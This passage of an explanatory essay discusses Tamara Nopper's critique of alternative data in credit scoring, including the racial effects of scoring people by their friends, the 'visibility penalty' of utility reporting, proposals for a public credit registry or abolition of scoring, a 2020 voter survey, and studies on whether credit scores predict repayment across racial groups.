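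Data about friends adds a further problem, which a hypothetical example can make exact. A town has equal numbers of Black and white residents. Because of differences in wealth and wages, 15% of its Black borrowers default and 5% of its white borrowers do. Two applicants, one Black and one white, have identical repayment records, and each record on its own implies a 6% risk of default. The town is segregated, so nine in ten of each applicant's friends are of the applicant's own race. The friends' default rates are then:

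White applicant's friends: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%

Black applicant's friends: 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 5% = 14%

If a lender gives equal weight to the applicant's record and the friends' records, it puts the white applicant's risk at 6% and the Black applicant's at 10%. With a cut-off of 8%, it approves one and refuses the other, although its formula contains no information about race. More generally,

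gap = w × (2s − 1) × (d₂ − d₁)

where w is the weight on friends, s is the share of friends who are of the applicant's own race, and d₂ and d₁ are the two groups' default rates. If people chose friends without regard to race, s would be 0.5 and the gap would disappear, even though the groups would still default at different rates.

The gap also grows as the score gives more weight to friends. With Wei and colleagues' weights for three friends, the gap would be 4.8 percentage points for an applicant whose own data are poor and about 1.8 points for one whose data are good. The largest penalty would fall on people with thin credit files, whom network data are supposed to help.

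A lender might answer that friends' defaults do predict an applicant's own, for instance because they all depend on the same employer. Even if that is true and the estimate is accurate, the Black applicant would still be penalized for other people's debts.

But American lenders have largely given up on social media data, so the argument now depends mostly on financial data, where it is weaker. Existing credit scores also carry racial inequality, so the new data should be judged by whether it carries more or less. Bank data could well carry less. Wu points out that lenders who read bank statements look back 12 months at most, while a setback can stay on a credit report for seven years. A borrower who lost a job three years ago and has since recovered may look much better on a bank statement than on a credit report.

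There is little evidence on who gains from alternative data. *Presumption of Creditworthiness* concludes that it has widened access to credit for some unscored people but has also increased privacy risks and the risk of racial discrimination. It also notes that scoring models that use such data can penalize thrift, since a young adult who saves money by living with parents has no rent payments to show. At the German furniture retailer in Berg and colleagues' study, new data changed which customers could buy on credit but hardly changed how many. None of this shows that alternative data has narrowed the racial gap in lending.

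### The visibility penalty

In her House submission, Nopper introduces the term "visibility penalty" to describe how people may become easier to punish when they become more visible within a system that already discriminates. She connects it to "compulsory visibility", in which companies or governments impose exposure on people and call it inclusion.

Her main example is a late utility bill. Gas and electric companies often tolerate late payment before they cut off service, and most report customers to the bureaus only when they are very far behind. If a household gets a large heating bill in January and pays it in March, the company might keep the heat on and not report the late payment. If the company had to send the bureaus a full monthly record, the same household would get a late-payment mark. Nopper told Weeks that the same could happen to tenants whose landlords informally allow them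 an extra month.

Wu cited data from utility companies and regulators showing that between 17% and 38% of low-income and energy-assistance customers were behind on their bills. Many states forbid winter shut-offs for elderly or otherwise vulnerable customers, and Wu feared that reporting would undermine this protection by pushing people to pay for heat before food. But by the same figures, 62% to 83% of these customers were not behind, and full reporting might give many of them a better record. That possible benefit has to be weighed against the penalty for customers who are behind.

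People whom lenders already refuse often have nothing to lose by being scored when they apply for a mortgage or a credit card, but they have more to lose elsewhere. Wu noted that employers and insurers may treat a blank record better than a bad one, and several states have laws to ensure that insurers do not treat people without a score worse than people with an average one. Someone who agrees to utility reporting in the hope of getting a credit card could therefore pay more for car insurance. The idea of a visibility penalty is most convincing in cases like this, where data collected for one purpose harms people when it is used for another.

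Wu's solution is to let customers choose whether to share their utility payments through their bank records. This protects people better than automatic reporting, but if everyone with a good record shares it, lenders may start to treat a refusal as a bad sign. The choice also offers little protection to applicants who cannot get the loan without sharing.

### Regulation, a public registry and an end to scoring

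In the House submission, Nopper proposes three remedies, each more radical than the last. The first is stronger regulation of the existing industry, particularly on transparency, data breaches and errors. A 2012 federal study, cited by Wu (2021) in *A Biased, Broken System*, found that one in five consumers had a verified error in a credit report, and one in 20 had an error serious enough to lead to refusal or a higher price. Consumers have little leverage over the bureaus. Demos' *A Biased, Broken System* observes that they are not the bureaus' customers and cannot take their business elsewhere.

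Nopper would replace the private bureaus with a public credit registry. She endorses a proposal from the progressive think tank Demos that a witness from the libertarian Cato Institute summarized for Congress. Over seven years, lenders would move their reporting to a registry within the CFPB, after which they could not use any other bureau's data. Employers, landlords and insurers could not use the registry's data. The registry would also develop new scoring formulas to reduce racial disparities, partly by using alternative data.

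A registry would remove the profit motive, but a late heating bill would do as much damage in a public file as in a private one. Nopper acknowledges this and calls for much more research on which alternative data a registry could include without creating a visibility penalty. The ban on other uses would probably help more than public ownership, because a bad record can be worse than none in hiring and insurance. Congress could enact the ban without creating a registry. The bureaus' trade group, the Consumer Data Industry Association (2021), called the registry plan a "government takeover" that would hurt consumers and destabilize the financial system.

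*Presumption of Creditworthiness* proposes that lenders offer unscored people a first loan on terms like those for borrowers with very good scores, or that the law forbid lenders to refuse people simply for having no score. Neither change needs a registry or more data, so both answer the complaint about exclusion without exposing anyone's bills. Neither would help people who already have a low score, and some lenders would lose money on borrowers they could not assess.

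Nopper's last proposal is to eliminate credit scoring. She told Weeks that a public registry is a useful short-term step if it starts a larger political debate, but not the goal, because people would still have to borrow, and be scored, to meet basic needs. She would make housing, health care and education public goods, so that people would owe less. That would shrink the problem considerably, but lenders would still need a way to decide on the loans that people wanted. The loan officers who made those decisions before credit scores discriminated too, as Nopper's own history of FICO shows.

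## How the chapter has been used and cited

Nopper brought the chapter into policy debate in her August 2020 report for Data for Progress, a progressive polling and policy group. She quotes the definition of digital character only once in the report, which is mostly about ordinary credit files and bill payments. But the report includes a voter survey with separate questions about bills and social media. Rhode Island College, where Nopper taught sociology, credits the chapter and the report with drawing policymakers' attention before the House committee invited her submission.

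### What voters thought of alternative data

Data for Progress surveyed a web panel on July 24 and 25, 2020. Nopper reports a sample of 1,318 likely voters, although the tables show a weighted total of 1,367. The margin of error was 2.7 percentage points. One question asked about adding rent, utility and cell phone payments to credit reports, and another asked about adding social media activity.

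| | Bill payments: support | Bill payments: oppose | Social media: support | Social media: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 28% | 26% | 62% |
| Women | 49% | 33% | 15% | 71% |
| Men | 63% | 24% | 39% | 51% |
| Black | 43% | 38% | 36% | 50% |
| White | 58% | 27% | 24% | 65% |
| Under 45 | 56% | 30% | 49% | 40% |
| 45 and over | 55% | 28% | 16% | 71% |

Opinions about bills hardly varied with age, but opinions about social media varied greatly, and voters under 45 were the only group with more support than opposition there. Women were much more opposed than men. Nopper wonders whether women feared that lenders would use their posts against them, but the survey didn't include a question about reasons.

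White voters' support fell by 34 points between the first question and the second, while Black voters' support fell by only 7. Black voters were less supportive of using the data that advocates of inclusion usually recommend, but also less opposed to using the data that most other people rejected. The Black subsample was small (184 after weighting, which implies a margin of error of about 7 points), so the gaps with white voters are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain.

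Nopper warns policymakers against using these results to justify alternative data. Both questions included the statement that supporters "claim this will help those with limited or invisible credit histories", and neither included a risk, such as a late heating bill appearing on a credit report. That wording could well have raised support for using both bills and social media, but it can't explain why using bills was so much more popular, because it was the same in both questions.

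The same caution applies to a result that fits Nopper's argument better. In the survey, 57% supported a public credit registry and 24% opposed it, but the question described the registry as more transparent and free of profit-making companies and gave no drawbacks. Support was 60% among white voters and 49% among Black voters. The gap was wider on publishing how scores are calculated, which 71% of white voters and 50% of Black voters supported. Nopper asks what harm Black respondents might expect from publication. The survey can't answer that, but it's a good question for anyone who proposes transparency as a remedy for racial inequality.

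Nopper's most urgent recommendations concerned the pandemic. She wanted to suspend negative credit reporting, which 59% of respondents supported, and permanently remove medical debt from credit reports, which 61% supported. Congress had already shelved a bill for a four-month suspension. She cites an Urban Institute study of people devastated by Hurricane Sandy, whose scores were still 10 points lower on average four years later. Payments missed because of a flood look the same in a credit file as any others, even though they aren't evidence of a borrower's sense of responsibility.

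### Credit files and immigration enforcement

Hoffman's *Debt and Policing* (2021) cites the chapter as evidence, first in a short history of the FICO score and then for the claim that fintech lenders collect alternative data under "the guise of generously serving the credit invisible". Neither passage uses the concept of digital character. Hoffman comes close to it by calling the standardized credit score "a black-box proxy for character", but Nopper treats that score as an older competitor to the new digital profiles.

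Hoffman also cites Nopper's 2020 report for the figure that almost 20% of adults had no credit score. Hoffman calls all of them "credit invisible", although many had a credit file.

The article is more valuable for its account of how credit data is used outside lending. Hoffman argues that credit reporting and policing developed together in the United States. The Mercantile Agency, an early credit bureau, had just over 300 correspondents reporting on local people in 1844 and more than 10,000 thirty years later, and the FBI later drew on the bureaus' files to build its own. More recently, Immigration and Customs Enforcement searched Equifax utility records through CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database, to find and arrest immigrants. Some of them might have had little ordinary credit history but were traceable through their utility accounts.

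This links credit to policing much more directly than a lender's refusal of a loan does, and it makes the visibility penalty more serious than a higher insurance price. But ICE needed an address, not a score, so abolishing credit scores would leave the practice intact unless Congress also restricted who can buy or search the files. A public registry would hold similar records inside the federal government, so immigrants would be safer only if the law barred other agencies from access.

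Hoffman wants to abolish "credit surveillance" and the debt people take on to pay for necessities, and to replace them with public provision and community-controlled finance. Hoffman is more suspicious than Nopper of reforms short of abolition, because wider access to credit brings more people into credit files.

### Credit scoring as a carceral practice

In *Credit Scoring as a Carceral Practice*, Friedline, Stewart and colleagues (2024) develop this idea into a theory of credit scoring as a technology of discipline and punishment "in the afterlife of slavery", meaning the racial order that outlived slavery's legal end. People need loans, homes and sometimes jobs, and a low score makes these more expensive or unavailable. On this view, the higher price is a punishment, and the fear of it disciplines people who still have good scores. Because scores are seen as objective, the punishment looks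 like the borrower's own fault.

The team wrote a shorter version, *Bad Credit*, for Inquest, a magazine about ending mass incarceration. In it they compare scores with the risk assessments that courts use in sentencing. They argue that both let an institution use a number to avoid responsibility for its decisions, while the person scored suffers the consequences of any mistake. Lenders and landlords can use scores this way. The comparison is weaker on the severity of the harm, since being refused a loan is less serious than being sent to prison, and the essay relies on poverty and debt collection to connect the two.

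The essay credits Nopper with the phrase "the datafication of social life" and with research showing that social media activity may influence credit scores, although many people oppose its use. It doesn't name the chapter. The claim about opposition matches her 2020 survey. The claim about credit scores needs qualifying, because the lenders she described looked at social media when making their own loan decisions, which is different from a Facebook post changing someone's FICO score.

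Friedline and colleagues tested their theory against 51 academic studies of credit scoring published between 1971 and 2021. They found that the studies mostly took the benefits of competition and free markets for granted, and that most relied on data belonging to credit bureaus or lenders. Many did not account for race when examining who got loans and who defaulted. They concluded that this literature provides an "alibi" for racism, since a bank can refuse Black applicants because of their scores without ever having to defend an assumption about their character.

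The complaint about data is strong, since outsiders can't easily check results that depend on a company's private files. The complaint about free-market assumptions matters less, because a researcher can make those assumptions and still count defaults correctly. The alibi argument also has support in law. Nopper's 2020 report cites the legal scholar Cassandra Jones Havard, who distinguishes an older form of discrimination, denying people credit, from a newer one, selling them worse loans. Anti-discrimination law works better against intentional conduct, and a lender can defend the worse loan by pointing to the score.

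Friedline and colleagues conclude that the history of credit scoring rules out reform. They argue that past attempts to soften its racial effects brought more surveillance of the poorest people, which is close to Nopper's warning about inclusion. They call for abolition as part of a broader move away from capitalism, and write that they don't yet know what would follow it.

### Whether credit scores predict repayment

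According to the Inquest essay, the team was most surprised by the finding that credit scoring has "consistently failed to predict" whether borrowers will repay. This is a much stronger claim than the rest of the review supports. A study that leaves out race hasn't tested whether scores still predict outcomes once race is included, but that doesn't show that scores fail. Where studies did include race, the review found that the link between scores and outcomes was often weaker and sometimes not statistically significant, but a weaker link still means that scores have some predictive value.

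Taking account of race is still a sensible test. If scores predicted default only by standing in for race, they would not help predict which of two borrowers of the same race was more likely to default. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes almost exactly this test. Its staff matched 301,536 anonymous TransUnion files from June 2003 with Social Security records of race, sex and age, then checked the same people's files again in December 2004. In every major group, people with higher scores were less likely to have fallen seriously behind on their payments.

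The staff also built their own scoring model and estimated it again using people of only one race. The scores hardly changed, which suggests that the items in the model were not substitutes for race. They did find that the length of a person's credit history partly substituted for age. The study covered only scores based on credit bureau files, so it is not evidence for scoring people by their friends or browsing.

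In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) had far more data. They linked credit files to census and tax records for over 25 million people and used VantageScore 4.0.

| | Average score, 2020 | At least 90 days behind in the four years before age 30 | With a score of 650 at age 35 to 42, fell behind within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 719 | 36% | 47% |
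| Black | 621 | 73% | 61% |
| Asian | 746 | 20% | 39% |

Black people with a score of 650 fell behind on payments more often than white people with the same score, a pattern the Federal Reserve had also found in 2007. If the score exaggerated the risk of lending to Black borrowers as a group, they would have fallen behind less often. VantageScore's researchers reported no racial bias in 2022, but they had guessed people's race from their zip codes, and Bakker and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to that method. The economists Blattner and Nelson found no such gap among mortgage applicants, so the pattern may not hold for every kind of borrower.

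The score may still be unfair, because a score can predict risk accurately and still disadvantage people who would have repaid. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and in both groups a low score means a 50% risk of default and a high score means a 10% risk. In the first group 20 people have low scores, and in the second 60 do. The first group then contains 82 people who repay, 10 of whom had low scores. The second contains 66 who repay, 30 of whom had low scores. A reliable borrower therefore has a 12% chance of a low score in the first group and a 45% chance in the second, although the score means the same thing in both. Bakker and colleagues found this kind of disparity in real scores, with gaps remaining even between people with the same later record of delinquency.

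A score that predicts risk well provides a better alibi for racism than one that predicts it poorly, because the lender can truthfully say that the score predicts risk. Friedline and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that scores "can't provide an alibi for racism and predict risk at the same time".

Bakker and colleagues' results also complicate Nopper's argument that paying bills on time depends on wealth, employment and wages. Income and wealth together accounted for at most 10% to 35% of the gaps in falling behind, and similar gaps remained even among people who consistently earned more than $300,000 a year. By comparing children who moved at different ages, the researchers estimated that childhood surroundings explained at least half of the differences between hometowns. This finding doesn't support treating the score as a measure of character, since children don't choose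 where they grow up.

The most common negative marks against young adults were phone, television, electricity and gas bills that had gone to collection, which strengthens the case for reporting on-time payments as well.

A narrower criticism has better evidence, that scores are less accurate for the people lenders have served worst. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores: Performance and Equity*, compared a widely used score with their own machine learning model and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and ranked them as more creditworthy. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, also found that scores were less reliable for underserved groups, but attributed this to thin credit files. These files give any model little information, so people who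 repay reliably get the same score as riskier borrowers.

The two studies suggest different remedies. Albanesi and Vamossy's result suggests that companies could treat many of these borrowers more fairly with the data they already have. Blattner and Nelson concluded that more advanced prediction can't fix the problem, because missing information is its main cause. If they are right, scoring these borrowers accurately would require collecting more data about them, which carries the risks of exposure that Nopper describes.
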